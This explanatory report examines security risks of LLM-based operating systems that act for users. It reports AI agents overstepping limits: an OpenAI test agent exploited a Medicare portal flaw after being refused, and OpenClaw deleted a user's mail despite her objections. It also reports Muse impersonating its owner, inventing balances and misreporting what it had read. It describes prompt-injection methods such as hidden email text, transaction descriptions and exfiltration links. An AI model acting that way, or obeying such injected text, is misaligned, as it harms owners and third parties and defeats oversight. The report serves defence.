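# Security risks of an LLM-based operating system that holds personal and financial data and acts for its user

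## What an LLM-based operating system is and how it carries out a request

In an LLM-based operating system, one large language model (LLM) takes a person's requests, chooses which programs to call, manages stored data and acts through the person's accounts. An LLM is a program, trained on very large amounts of text, that takes in text and produces more text. It cannot open a mailbox or pay a bill by itself, so other software feeds it the person's mail, files and bank data and turns some of its output into actions. The security problem arises because the same system holds private data, reads text that strangers have written, and can send messages or spend money in its owner's name.

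When a user tells the assistant to pay an invoice that a plumber has emailed, the system has to find the email, read the amount and the account number, check that there is enough money, and make the payment. A chatbot can explain an invoice that the user pastes into it, but the user still has to make the payment. A chatbot also generally waits for the next message, whereas Dots, the personal agents that OpenAI launched in September 2026, keep working between messages. *OpenAI just launched Dots*, from Tom's Guide, focuses on this difference.

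An LLM-based operating system differs from other programs that act for a user in the range of tasks it can do. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) adopts a definition from the programmer Simon Willison: "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." That definition also covers single-purpose agents, such as coding agents, which edit and test software. The paper excludes coding agents because their makers control fairly tightly where they run and what they can call. An LLM-based operating system has no such fixed job. The same model can read the owner's mail, use the browser and reach the bank, and the owner can add functions by installing third-party components.

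In a conventional operating system with an assistant added, such as Windows or Android, ordinary code decides which programs run and what they can access, each application manages its own data, and the assistant is one more application. In an LLM-based operating system, the model chooses the programs and passes data between them. A conventional operating system still runs underneath and manages the processor, memory and disk, so the name is partly a metaphor. People have used the metaphor in two ways, which lead to different security designs.

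### The model as kernel and the model as untrusted user

The kernel is the core program of an operating system. It allocates the machine's resources and decides which requests from other programs to grant. In 2023 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy described LLMs as "the kernel process of a new Operating System" rather than as chatbots. According to *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (Lin, Pao and colleagues, 2026), the line caught on because it described something already happening. The idea became known as the "LLM OS".

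Several research groups have independently explored parts of an LLM-based operating system. MemGPT addresses the fixed maximum length of the text a model can take in at once. A conventional operating system copes with scarce memory by moving blocks of data between memory and disk, so that each program seems to have more memory than the machine holds. MemGPT similarly moves text between the model's input and outside storage. AIOS, another research system, treats the model as the kernel and surrounds it with a scheduler, a context manager and a memory manager. Lin and colleagues list several more such projects and point out that some of their makers treat the model as the processor, while others treat it as the kernel.

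In a design that Pirch and colleagues described in May 2026, the kernel is the runtime, the ordinary software around the model, rather than the model itself. The model is treated like a human user of a shared computer. It may request anything, but the runtime grants only what the rules allow. The design follows an old assumption in operating-system security that some user will eventually fall for a phishing message or install something malicious, and that the machine should stay secure anyway. Someone who manipulates a language model can likewise get arbitrary output from it, and Pirch and colleagues judge that making models resistant to this seems infeasible in the foreseeable future.

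In the invoice example, if the model is the kernel, it decides whether the payment goes ahead, and nothing beneath it checks the decision. If the model is an untrusted user, it can only request the payment, and the runtime can block the request unless the sum is under a limit or the owner has confirmed it. Lin and colleagues propose to keep both pictures by dividing the system into a probabilistic plane of model output and a deterministic plane of control. Their paper is a conceptual survey without experiments, but the two papers largely agree that fixed code should do the controlling.

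The second picture is more useful for security. Everything else on a machine has to trust the kernel, and the model is poorly suited to that role because a stranger's email might steer it. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the user whom the kernel restricts on a shared computer usually suffers the consequences of his own mistakes, while here the model acts as the user and the owner's money is at risk. A kernel also checks permissions, with little information about what an action is for. A runtime can establish that the system may pay 180 euros from this account, but access rules alone cannot establish whether the account number in the email belongs to the plumber.

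### The parts of the system

The *central model*, or orchestrator, decides what the system does next. It may run on the owner's machine or on a provider's servers. The *runtime* builds the model's input, finds requests for action in its output, carries them out and stores the results. It can also keep logs and protect passwords. The *context* is all the text the model receives at one step, and the runtime builds a new one for each request.

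A *tool* is a program with a defined set of arguments that the model can call, for example to send an email, query a calendar or run a command on the machine. *Downloaded components* add further functions. Some are plugins or tool servers, which often connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard interface between models and outside tools. Others are skills. A skill is mainly a written description of how to reach a goal, though it can include programs. The model reads the description and chooses the tool calls itself, so the same skill can lead to different actions depending on the model and the rest of the context. Pirch and colleagues report that marketplaces offer more than a million skills.

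*Memory* carries information from one session to the next. In the systems that Pirch and colleagues examined, it consists of text files, some for lasting lessons and some for daily notes. The system condenses these files when they outgrow the context. ChatGPT's memory can draw on past chats, saved files and content from connected apps such as Gmail, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*. A *sub-agent* is another model instance that takes over part of a task. For example, the central model might give a sub-agent a long contract to summarize.

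Messages enter and leave through the *gateway*, which checks who is allowed to talk to the system, for instance by pairing it with the owner's phone or keeping a list of accepted accounts. Timers and signals from other software can also start the loop, so the system may begin work without a request from its owner.

### The invoice task with no attacker present

Suppose the system has tools for mail, bank data and payments, and its runtime holds every payment until the user confirms it. When the user writes a one-sentence request, the runtime collects the standing instructions, the descriptions of tools and skills, the relevant notes from memory and the recent conversation, adds the request at the end, and sends everything to the central model. The model returns text in a fixed format that names a tool and its arguments. The runtime parses that text, runs the tool, appends the result to the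 list of messages and calls the model again. This repeats until the model signals that the task is complete or the number of steps reaches a preset maximum.

| Stage | What enters the context | Who wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Standing instructions; descriptions of tools and skills | The maker of the system; the authors of any downloaded components |
| Preparation | Notes from memory | Mostly the central model in earlier sessions, drawing on the user's words and on content it had read |
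| Request | "Pay the plumber's invoice that came by email" | The user |
| Mail search | A call to the mail tool, then a list of senders and subject lines | The central model, then everyone whose email matched |
| Reading | The message and its attachment, with amount, due date and account number | The plumber, or the plumber's billing software |
| Bank check | Balance and recent transactions | The bank, and in part the businesses whose descriptions appear on the transactions |
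| Proposal | A call to the payment tool with payee, account number and amount | The central model, which copies the details from the invoice |
| Approval | A confirmation | The user |
| Payment | A receipt or an error message | The payment service |
| Report | "The plumber's invoice is paid" | The central model |

The user wrote two of these entries. The account number, which determines where the money goes, came from the email. When the email is genuine, this is convenient because the user does not have to type the number. But it also means that the system cannot simply ignore text from outsiders. It has to take the facts from the plumber's message and leave the decisions to the user. The runtime can label each entry by source, but the model still receives them all as one body of text. Pirch and colleagues found that all four systems they tested put trusted and untrusted material into a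 shared context.

The final report is a single line, but the list of messages behind it contains the bank balance, the transactions and any other mail the search returned. How much of this the user sees depends on the gateway and its settings. After the payment, the system may also save a note containing the plumber's account number. When the next plumbing bill arrives, the system retrieves that number from its own notes. Unless the runtime recorded where the number came from, the note won't show that an outsider supplied it.

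### Terms from computer security

Security engineers had names for most of these difficulties long before language models existed. A *principal* is a person or program on whose behalf an action is taken. The user is the principal for the payment. The plumber supplies text and receives money but has no authority over the user's account.

*Authority* is the set of actions a component can carry out, whoever prompted them. It is often much wider than the request. The user may ask for one payment, but a payment tool with a stored login may be able to pay anyone. Authority can also depend on settings in more than one place. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* distinguishes the permissions granted by an outside provider, such as a mail service, from the settings that determine when ChatGPT may read from the account or act through it, and an action needs both.

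*Least privilege* is the rule that each component gets only the authority its task needs. Pirch and colleagues give the example of a weather skill, which doesn't need access to private email. For the invoice, the rule would mean access to one message and permission to pay one sum to one payee. Such permissions are hard to set in advance because nobody knows what the owner will ask for next, and owners want these systems because they can do many different tasks.

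A *confused deputy* is a program that someone tricks into misusing its legitimate authority. The system becomes one if a false invoice reaches the mailbox and the system pays it. The payment tool works correctly, and the bank receives a valid order from its customer's account. The fraudster hasn't stolen a password or broken into any system, so defences that look for intruders can miss the fraud entirely.

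The *trusted computing base* consists of the parts whose failure breaks the security of the whole system. Here it includes the conventional operating system underneath, the runtime, and the store that holds the passwords. In some designs it also includes the central model, for example when the model alone decides which payments go out. Operating-system researchers have tried since the late 1970s to keep this core small, because people can only audit so much code. Including a large language model works against that goal, because the model is very large and hard to audit.

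A *reference monitor* is a mechanism that checks every access, cannot be bypassed or altered, and is simple enough to verify. Unix-like systems come close for stored data, because almost every attempt to read it passes through a single kernel function that can refuse it. A standing instruction that tells the model to ask before paying is not a reference monitor, because it works only if the model follows it, and text that enters the context later can override it. A runtime that blocks every payment call until the user confirms comes much closer, provided the model has no other way to pay, such as a browser with a saved card.

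### Systems in use in late 2026

OpenClaw is the best-known system that owners run themselves. Its developers released it as open-source software in November 2025, and by May 2026 it had more than 360,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub, making it the sixth most-starred project there. Pirch and colleagues describe it as working across local files, system commands, email, calendars, web services and other accounts. For this, the owner supplies account credentials, the keys to a model service and access to files. OpenClaw can also extend itself by installing skills from a marketplace or changing its own code. People have entrusted agents of this type with running smart-home devices and trading shares.

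Meta offers a hosted counterpart, Muse, which the user talks to in its own app or in WhatsApp. Meta gives each Muse its own virtual machine, a software-simulated computer in Meta's cloud that holds both the agent and the user's data. Muse can open a browser, fill in forms, book travel and negotiate on the user's behalf, and it keeps working after the user closes the app. The user chooses how much access Muse has to each service, such as whether it can only read email or also send it. Muse pays with a single-use card number through Link, a service of the payment company Stripe. According to Meta, Muse checks with the user before sensitive actions such as sending an email or making a purchase. The Indian Express' *OpenAI's Dots explained* cites an estimate by the market-research firm Sensor Tower that Muse had about 2.8 million downloads in its first two weeks.

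OpenAI launched Dots on 29 September 2026. Each dot runs on the GPT-6 Astra model, has its own cloud computer and can connect to more than 4,000 apps, according to *dots のご紹介* (2026), the Japanese version of OpenAI's launch announcement. Its owner can reach it through ChatGPT, text message, Slack or Teams. The Indian Express reports that it signs in to websites with saved passwords without exposing them to the model. When it has no assignment, it looks for useful work on its own, with read-only access to connected apps. At other times, the owner's rules determine which actions it takes alone, which need approval and which it may never take. Tom's Guide reports that a separate review checks actions that could affect accounts or share information, and that users must always change passwords themselves.

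At first, Dots were available only to subscribers on the more expensive plans and to organisations that switched the feature on. On 2 December, OpenAI announced in *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* that it was extending them to the Plus plan worldwide and turning them on by default for enterprise customers. In one suggested use, which resembles the plumber's invoice example, a dot detects an unexpected rise in the internet bill and looks for a better deal.

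ChatGPT has had access to bank data since May 2026, at first only for American Pro subscribers. Users link their accounts through Plaid, a company that connects banks to other software. According to OpenAI, as reported in MacRumors' *ChatGPT Can Now Connect to Your Financial Accounts for Budgeting Advice* (2026), ChatGPT can then see balances, transactions, investments and liabilities, but it cannot see full account numbers or change anything in the accounts. Quartz (2026) also reports that it cannot move money. The feature is now available to US users on the Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans, who can also connect their credit reports, according to OpenAI's *Finances in ChatGPT*.

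With the bank connection alone, the agent could check whether its owner can afford the plumber's bill but could not pay it. To pay, a dot can use ChatGPT Wallet, which requires the owner's approval and a biometric check such as a fingerprint, or make approved purchases with cards already saved on merchants' websites, as Tom's Guide's *7 rules you should give your ChatGPT Dot* explains. Either method might work if the plumber takes cards online. OpenClaw has no fixed boundary between viewing an account and paying from it, because an owner who gives it a bank login lets it do whatever that login allows. Even in the hosted products, the limits apply to each connection separately, while the agent can use all of them together. A dot can use connections its owner made earlier in ChatGPT, within the permissions granted at the time, and Tom's Guide warns that these may add up to more access than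 the owner realises.

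## Data, credentials and authority, and how they are misused without an attacker

When a user connects an account to an LLM-based operating system, the system usually gains data, credentials and authority together. Data is information about the user or other people, such as messages, transactions and health records. A credential is anything a service accepts as proof of identity, such as a password, an access token that lets another program into an account without the password, or a session cookie that a website leaves in a browser to keep the user logged in. The system's authority may include sending a message, buying something, deleting a file or signing a contract.

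To pay a plumber, the system reads data (the invoice and the bank balance), uses credentials (a mailbox token and a payment service login), and exercises its authority to send money. Any one of the three can be misused without the others, and the owner can repair only some of the resulting losses.

### What each loss looks like

Data is lost when someone reads it without being entitled to, and the owner cannot reverse this. Ebrahim Bagheri of the University of Toronto explains in the Los Angeles Times' *He let Meta's AI agent sell a keyboard* (2026) that an agent with access to a credit card takes in the whole transaction history almost at once. Withdrawing access later does not undo this. Turning off memory sharing between a dot and ChatGPT does not automatically delete what the dot has already received. When a user disconnects a bank from ChatGPT, OpenAI has up to 30 days to delete the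 data, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Wants ChatGPT to View Your Bank Accounts*. Neither measure deletes copies that the system has already sent to somebody else.

Owners also tend to forget what their accounts contain. Engadget's *Don't let the adorable AI agents fool you* points out that anyone who has emailed a copy of an ID, a tax document or a medical record exposes it by connecting the mailbox. The mailbox also holds messages from friends and relatives, who never agreed to let an agent read them. The Insider's *ИИ-агент Meta Muse без ведома пользователей читал их сообщения в Signal* reports that the Irish Data Protection Commission got X to stop training AI on other people's data that its agent, Grok Bot, had collected, such as holiday photos sent to a friend who uses the agent.

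The owner of a stolen credential can change the password or cancel the token, but that doesn't undo what the thief has already read or done. The 2022 breach at Medibank, Australia's largest private health insurer, shows how much access a single login can give. IDM's *Medibank security failures revealed by OAIC* summarises the Australian Information Commissioner's allegations in court. A contractor's employee had saved Medibank logins in his browser profile at work, the browser copied them to his personal computer, and malware stole them there. One login was for an administrator account with access to most of the company's systems, and remote access required no second proof of identity. The thief took 520 gigabytes of data, and the breach affected 9.7 million people. An agent that uses a browser with saved logins may rely on the same kind of credential store.

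A system can also give a model authority without exposing the credential to it. Muse's main agent works with tokens that stand in for passwords and card numbers, according to the Indian news outlet Mathrubhumi. Someone who manipulates the model then can't extract the card number, but might still get the model to buy something.

Whether a user can undo a misuse of authority depends on the action. Shops often refund purchases, but a bank transfer is hard to recall, and a signed contract usually binds the user unless the other party agrees to release them. Deleted files can be recovered only if a copy exists. 404 Media's *Meta Director of AI Safety Allows AI Agent to Accidentally Delete Her Inbox* reports that Summer Yue, who directs alignment work at Meta's superintelligence lab, gave the agent OpenClaw access to her inbox and then had to scramble to stop it from deleting her mail. Gizmodo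 reports that it deleted all her emails while she pleaded with it to stop. The accounts differ on how much she lost, but in both the agent kept its authority to delete mail despite her objections.

### Two accounts that do not fit the labels

Read-only bank access limits what the system can do with an account, but the data it exposes can still reveal a lot about the user. ChatGPT's bank connection, for example, gives the system neither a way to pay nor a full account number that a thief could use, but it does show transactions. A payment that arrives every month reveals the user's income and often the employer. Payments to a pharmacy, a clinic, a political party or a bar reveal health, opinions and habits, and a run of late fees reveals money trouble. The data can also help someone misuse authority elsewhere. A fraudster who knows that the user paid a plumber 180 euros in March can write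 a much more convincing false invoice in April.

An email inbox holds personal data and also works as a credential for other accounts, because many services let customers reset a forgotten password through an emailed link. Rishi Bhargava, a co-founder of the identity-security company Descope, warns in Tom's Guide's *3 accounts you should think twice about letting an AI agent access* that an agent with access to email could reset the passwords for its owner's bank and shops. Bhargava sells products in this field, but the mechanism he describes is easy to check. Permission to read mail may be enough, because the link arrives as a message. A second proof of identity, such as a code sent to the owner's phone, blocks this route unless the system can also read the code, as it might if it has access to the phone's notifications.

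OpenAI requires dot owners to change passwords themselves. That rule limits what a dot does, but it doesn't help if somebody else gets access to the mail. Connecting a mailbox therefore puts at risk both the messages and the accounts that use the address for recovery.

### Impersonation, lockout and the bill

Impersonation harms the people who receive the messages as well as the owner. Last September, Muse handled a Facebook Marketplace sale for Matt Robb, a Toronto content creator who reviews consumer technology. The buyer thought throughout that he was talking to Robb, according to Bot Mutiny's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Shared a Seller's Home Address* (2026), which relays an interview in the Guardian. The buyer arrived with his wife and daughter and texted that he was there. Muse falsely replied that Robb was there too, and the family waited for 20 minutes. Robb, who had known nothing about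 the sale, later explained what had happened, and the two men made up.

In a lockout, the owner loses access to an account while somebody else controls it. According to the article *Whoops*, attackers took over Instagram accounts in 2026 by getting Meta's AI support assistant to link a new email address to each account. The owner usually has to persuade the provider that the account is his. This is harder if he has also lost the connected mailbox, since the provider would normally use it to contact him.

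An agent can cost its owner money by buying things or by using a paid service. If the model service behind OpenClaw charges by use, for example, an agent stuck in a loop can run up a bill. Muse's terms of service make users responsible for what the agent does, so an owner has a weak case for a refund.

| Harm | In the invoice example | Can the owner undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | A stranger learns the user's bank balance | No |
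| Stolen credential | A thief copies the token for the mailbox | The owner can cancel the token, but earlier use stands |
| Unwanted payment | The money goes to the wrong account | Sometimes, if the bank or the recipient cooperates |
| Deletion | The invoice disappears with other mail | Only if a copy exists |
| Impersonation | The plumber gets a message agreeing to extra work | The owner can correct the message, but the plumber may already have done the work |
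| Lockout | Another person's address becomes the recovery address | Usually, through the provider and with a delay |
| Running up the bill | The system repeats a paid search hundreds of times | At the provider's discretion |

### Three causes that need no attacker

A thief or a hidden instruction can cause all of these harms, but so can a system that nobody has attacked. One cause is a *mistake*, in which the system states something false or does something that neither the user's request nor any setting called for. It might misread 180 euros as 1,800. Another is a *permission read too broadly*, in which the action falls within a setting the user accepted but did not expect to apply. A user who has chosen to always allow payments to tradespeople might find that the system has paid an invoice she meant to dispute.

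*Overreach* occurs when the model meets a limit and acts to get past it, for example by splitting a payment in two after the runtime refuses it for exceeding the owner's limit. Nobody can directly observe whether a model knew it was exceeding its scope, so the practical test is whether the limit appeared in its context before it acted. A log can show this, but the text of a complaint usually can't. In the deletion of Yue's mail, if her messages telling the agent to stop reached the model and it carried on, the case looks like overreach. If the runtime delivered them too late or dropped them from the context, it was a mistake.

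The causes need different fixes. Checking facts against a second source catches many mistakes. Narrower settings and clearer wording help with broad permissions, but a model that works around limits needs ones it cannot bypass.

### The reports about Muse

*As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (Reuters, 18 November 2026) is the largest published collection of such cases. People had downloaded Muse more than 10 million times by then. The reporters read more than two dozen internal posts in which Meta employees described unwanted actions by the agent. Many of the posts came from a feedback group for reporting problems, so they can't be used to estimate how often Muse goes wrong. A Meta spokesperson quoted in *Surprising messages from the Muse AI agent are unnerving Meta's own employees* (Ma, 2026) said that employees also use different versions of Muse from the public.

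Some employees received messages that seemed meant for other people, about childcare they had not requested or products they had not ordered. One employee was chatting with Muse about tides and fishing weather when it told him he had $2,722.58 at Capital One and $5,899.57 at Charles Schwab. He wrote that he had never shared a bank account with Muse or discussed banking with it, and he feared it was sending him somebody else's data.

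Meta's spokesperson called the cases isolated incidents. He said that many of the apparent mix-ups were hallucinations, false statements made up by a language model, and that Meta had already dealt with them. A member of the team behind Muse blamed built-in prompts meant to engage users between sessions, and said that the invented messages tended to be about uncomfortable subjects such as money and safety. Reuters could not establish whether the balances were real. Ma writes that the messages "were confirmed as hallucinations" but does not say who confirmed this.

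Meta's explanation is plausible, since language models produce precise but false figures, and no outsider has matched a balance to a real customer. But Meta has an interest in people believing it, and holds the logs that could be used to check it. In late September, a member of the same team had described a similar complaint as a temporary glitch that Meta resolved within a day, but the fishing message came in November.

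If the balances were real, the separation between customers failed, which Meta tries to prevent by giving each Muse its own virtual machine. No setting on the recipient's side could have protected the account holders. If Muse invented the balances, nobody's data leaked, but a user who relies on an invented balance may spend money that isn't in the account. Employees reported that Muse had told them about transactions that never took place and had made up prices for things they did buy, which cost them money.

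#### Signal messages read through other permissions

Another employee got a reminder from Muse to answer her sister on Signal, an encrypted messaging service. She wrote that she had not given Muse access to other apps. A colleague replied that he had found that Muse had permission to read notifications by default on Android phones.

Reuters tried to reproduce this with staff from Signal and the AI Now Institute, a non-profit that studies the social effects of AI. The testers asked Muse to read Signal messages on several kinds of device. The agent bypassed Connector, Meta's tool for linking apps to Muse, and used permissions the testers had granted during setup. On Android, it took the text from push notifications. On a Mac, it combined screenshots with Apple's accessibility tools, which help people with disabilities operate their computers. An iPhone blocked the same requests.

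Muse accessed Signal messages in tests without breaking Signal's encryption, according to IBTimes UK's *Meta's Muse AI Accessed Signal Messages in Tests*. Encryption protects a message as it travels between devices, but the recipient's phone has to display it in readable form, and Muse could access the text there. The testers asked Muse to do this, so the tests do not show how often it does so unasked. The only evidence on that is the employees' accounts.

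Meta and Google both replied that Android users must deliberately grant access to notifications. That is compatible with the employee's claim that nobody asked her about Signal. A person who agrees during setup to let Muse see notifications may not realise that these include the text of private messages from every app. The case therefore involves a broad permission rather than a break-in, and Meta partly controls how broadly Muse uses that permission. Apple responded by restricting accessibility access on Macs.

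Jason Aten, a columnist for Inc. magazine, had a similar dispute with Meta over the Messages app on his Mac. Meta says users must turn on two settings before Muse can read those messages, and Aten says he turned on neither. When he asked Muse how it knew about his conversations, it answered that it had seen only notifications. TechRadar's *Meta Muse read a writer’s private messages without permission* reports that he then found the synchronisation had reached row 187,462 of his message database. A model's account of its own access is poor evidence, whoever is right about the settings, so an owner who wants to know what the system has read needs a record from the runtime or the conventional operating system.

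#### The home address and the booking

Robb's keyboard sale combined two of the causes. According to Engadget, Robb later explained that Muse gave the buyer his home address because he had entered it as the pickup location and had chosen "allow always" instead of "allow one time". He had assumed that the agent would check with him before sending the address or accepting an offer. Muse also lets users limit a permission to one task, service, transaction or period, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). Robb could therefore have chosen a narrower permission, but he would have had to foresee that letting the agent handle a listing would also let it tell strangers where he lives.

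Muse also made mistakes that the setting doesn't explain. It falsely told the buyer that Robb was waiting for him. For another item, it apparently suggested that Robb would accept $100 less than the minimum he had set, which Meta acknowledged was an error. The broad permission made these mistakes worse because nobody reviewed the messages before they went out.

One Meta employee reported that Muse had booked a non-refundable Airbnb stay without permission. The published account doesn't include the request or the settings, so any of the three causes could explain the booking. Whatever the cause, a runtime that required confirmation before payment would probably have prevented it. The same runtime would not have prevented the release of Robb's address unless it also treated sending an address as a sensitive action.

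### Overreach in the Medicare case

The clearest recent example of overreach is an internal OpenAI agent that was assigned to research medical spending in June 2026. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* describes documents tabled in the Australian parliament, which show that the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then retrieved both public and non-public data from a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance system. According to OpenAI's notification, the agent found a flaw in the portal's public interface and used it without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records, personal information or credentials.

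OpenAI said that its models "took actions we did not intend", according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at an Australian parliamentary inquiry in October and called the breaches accidental, The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports. The company may well not have intended them, but "accidental" is a poor description of the agent's actions, because finding a flaw, using it and writing a test file are steps towards a goal. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026) describes an agent that met a refusal and got around it instead of stopping or looking for a lawful source.

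That sequence supports calling this overreach, though the published material does not include the agent's reasoning. It is also unclear whether anyone had told the agent to stay out of non-public systems. Ignoring such an instruction would be more worrying than never receiving one, but either way the closed portal was some indication that the data was off limits.

The Medicare case is good evidence that a capable model can respond to a refusal by looking for a way around it, but it does not show how often a consumer product such as Muse or dots would do so. The agent was an unreleased model under evaluation, running without the safeguards that OpenAI usually puts on its public models. Researchers gave it its task, and the harm fell on a government agency that had no relationship with it. A consumer agent normally has approval settings and a separate check on its actions, but it also starts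 with its owner's accounts already open. The research agent had to exploit a flaw to reach the files, whereas a consumer agent that ignored a refusal might only need to switch from a blocked payment tool to a card saved in the browser.

The two settings also differ in who would notice. OpenAI had recorded the breach internally by 12 August, almost two months after it happened, following a review of what it called billions of evaluation and training runs. It informed the Australian agency on 10 September by emailing a public inbox. The agency's systems had missed the intrusion. A person whose assistant did something similar at home would have no security team to search the logs, and might find out only when a stranger came to the door or from a bank statement.

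## Instructions hidden in what the system reads

Prompt injection occurs when the model treats text from someone other than the user as an instruction. The text can be in an email, a web page, a calendar invitation or the description of a bank transfer. Whoever wrote it needs no password, because the system fetches the text while working for the user.

Simon Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, in which a visitor types database commands into a website's form and the database runs them. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) complains that many people now use the term for jailbreaking, a different problem. In a jailbreak, the user tries to make the model break its maker's rules, for example by explaining how to make napalm, whereas in a prompt injection an outsider turns the system against the user. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) add in *The Attacker Moves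 Second* that jailbreaks usually aim at content that could harm the public, while injections harm particular people by leaking their data, deleting their files or sending mail in their name. Willison worries that developers who confuse the two will ignore injection, because they see dangerous answers as the model maker's problem.

Injection also differs from phishing, which deceives a person, and from a software exploit, which uses a programming flaw. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) makes the same distinction for the agent in the Atlas browser. The attacker targets the agent, and the browser itself may work as its developers intended.

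| Attack | Who carries it out | What fails | In the invoice example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaking | The user | The maker's rules for the model | The user talks the model into forging an invoice |
| Prompt injection | An outsider whose text the model reads | The separation between the user's instructions and other text | Text in the email directs the model to pay a different account |
| Phishing | An outsider | The user's judgement | The user believes a fake email and makes the payment herself |
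| Software exploit | An outsider | Ordinary program code | A crafted attachment runs the attacker's program on the user's computer |

A false invoice is harder to classify as prompt injection. If a fraudster sends a plausible bill with his own account number, the email contains a false fact but no instruction to the model, and a human bookkeeper might fall for it too. In practice, the boundary between injection and fraud is blurred. According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), the most effective real injections increasingly resemble social engineering, the manipulation of people through believable stories. A filter that looks for commands in incoming text will miss many of these, because it would have to recognise a lie, often without the necessary context.

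### How an email can steer the model

A language model receives its context as one sequence of tokens, which are short pieces of text, and extends it by repeatedly calculating a likely next token. The labels that the runtime uses to mark outside text are tokens in the same sequence. Training makes the model more likely to follow the user's text than the email's, but it still sometimes follows the email.

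People value these models because they follow instructions in ordinary language, but as Willison points out, they will follow instructions from anyone whose text reaches them.

Suppose a fraudster has taken over a plumber's email account. He sends the user a realistic invoice for 180 euros and adds a paragraph addressed to AI assistants, in letters too small or too pale for a person to notice. When the user asks the assistant to pay the invoice, the hidden paragraph enters the model's context along with the amount and the due date, and can influence everything the model does afterwards.

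The model may ignore the paragraph, or it may propose a payment to the fraudster's account. The runtime holds that payment until the user confirms it, but she sees the right sum, the right name and an account number she doesn't know by heart. Or the model may first search the mailbox for bank statements and email them to a stranger, then pay the plumber correctly and give the user the report she expected. The runtime in this example holds payments but not emails, so nothing stops the message.

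Reminding the model of its task gives little protection, because an attacker can present the harmful action as part of that task. Nasr and colleagues found that successful attacks commonly described the harmful action as a step that had to be completed before the user's request. Hidden instructions can also cause the system to save a note that takes effect weeks later, as the next section explains.

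### A leaked mailbox and a two-cent bank transfer

EchoLeak, which Aim Security disclosed in June 2025, is the best-known demonstration of such an attack on an office assistant. It targeted Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers questions using a person's mail, files and chats. The attacker sent one email containing hidden text, and the victim did not have to click on anything. When the victim later asked Copilot about a related subject, it retrieved the email along with confidential material. The hidden text could then make Copilot put some of that material in a web address that the victim's software would contact automatically.

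In EchoLeak, researchers got past Microsoft's filter for injected instructions and its block on outside links. The system did not reliably separate a stranger's email from confidential files in the same context, or reliably check what data outgoing requests carried. Microsoft fixed the service and said the flaw had affected no customers, so EchoLeak is evidence that such a theft was possible, but not a known case of one.

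Willison lists 14 earlier cases of the same kind, from ChatGPT in April 2023 to OpenAI's Operator agent in February 2025. The companies fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route through which the data left. These fixes protect users, but the model remains just as easy to manipulate, and a new tool can create another route for data to leave.

The bank check in the invoice task can expose the system to hidden instructions, because the sender of a transfer writes its description. *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant* (Vissers and Van hamme, 2026) describes a test of the assistant in the app of bunq, a European online bank with more than 20 million customers. The testers sent 0.02 euros to a customer's account with hidden instructions in the description. When the account holder asked for an overview of recent transactions, the assistant read the description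 and delivered a personalised phishing message inside the bank's app.

The attacker controlled only a line of text that any payer can write, and the system lacked a safeguard to separate transaction data from instructions. Vissers and Van hamme work for Blue41, a company that sells protection for AI agents and that bunq had brought in, so this is a vendor's account of its own success. The attack was a proof of concept with no reported victims. It is still instructive because it combined the injection with ordinary phishing, which the bank's name at the top of the screen made far more credible.

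### Willison's three conditions and Meta's Rule of Two

Willison argues that an attacker can easily steal data when a system combines three things:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content
- a way to communicate with the outside that could carry the data

An attacker can steal data through hidden instructions only if the system has access to private data, reads untrusted content that can carry the instructions, and has a way to send the data to the attacker. Email alone can meet all three conditions, since a mailbox holds secrets, accepts messages from strangers and can send replies. Data can also leave inconspicuously, for example through an image that the system loads or a link that it offers the user. Willison advises people who assemble their own tools to avoid combining all three conditions.

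Willison's conditions work less well as a test of whether a system can safely pay bills. An assistant that can read mail and make bank transfers but cannot send messages or open web pages has almost no way to send data out, apart from a few words in the payment reference. A fraudster who only wants the 180 euros can still get them, without taking any data, if the model uses his account number. Willison wrote the conditions for data theft and does not offer them as a general safety test, but a user could easily mistake them for one.

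Payment fraud does not require private data. SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning* describes a test by the security company Zscaler, which had found live websites with hidden text instructing agents to pay a small "license fee" in cryptocurrency. Zscaler built an agent with a web browser and a payment tool and tested it with 26 models in an isolated environment. Four of the models, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, made the payment. The fees were between one and five dollars, perhaps to stay below the spending limits that owners set. One attacker's wallet had received payments, but none matched the amount on the website, so there is no confirmed victim.

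A much larger loss may have occurred in May 2026. Attack of the Fanboy's *X user asked Grok to translate a Morse code message* reports that somebody obtained about $200,000 in crypto tokens by getting the chatbot Grok to translate a message and pass the result to Bankrbot, a second AI system with access to wallets. The attacker was Grok's user, so the message became an injection only when it reached Bankrbot under Grok's name. The details are uncertain because the outlet is a gaming site repeating another publication's story, but if the report is accurate, the attacker took money without taking any data.

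Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on Willison's conditions and covers payments. An agent may have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- **A:** it processes untrustworthy inputs
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- **C:** it changes state or communicates externally

Changing state means altering something in the world or in a computer system, which includes moving money. An agent that needs all three properties must not operate without a person's approval or some other reliable check. Meta intends the rule to apply until models can reliably detect and refuse injections.

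Paying the plumber's invoice involves an email from outside (A), access to the bank account (B), and a transfer (C). The system could drop A by reading only mail from trusted senders, but that would not stop the fraudster in the example, who writes from the plumber's real account. Without B, it could not use the bank account. It could drop C by preparing the transfer and leaving the user to send it, which is effectively asking for her approval. Meta likewise requires an imaginary travel assistant to ask before it pays a deposit.

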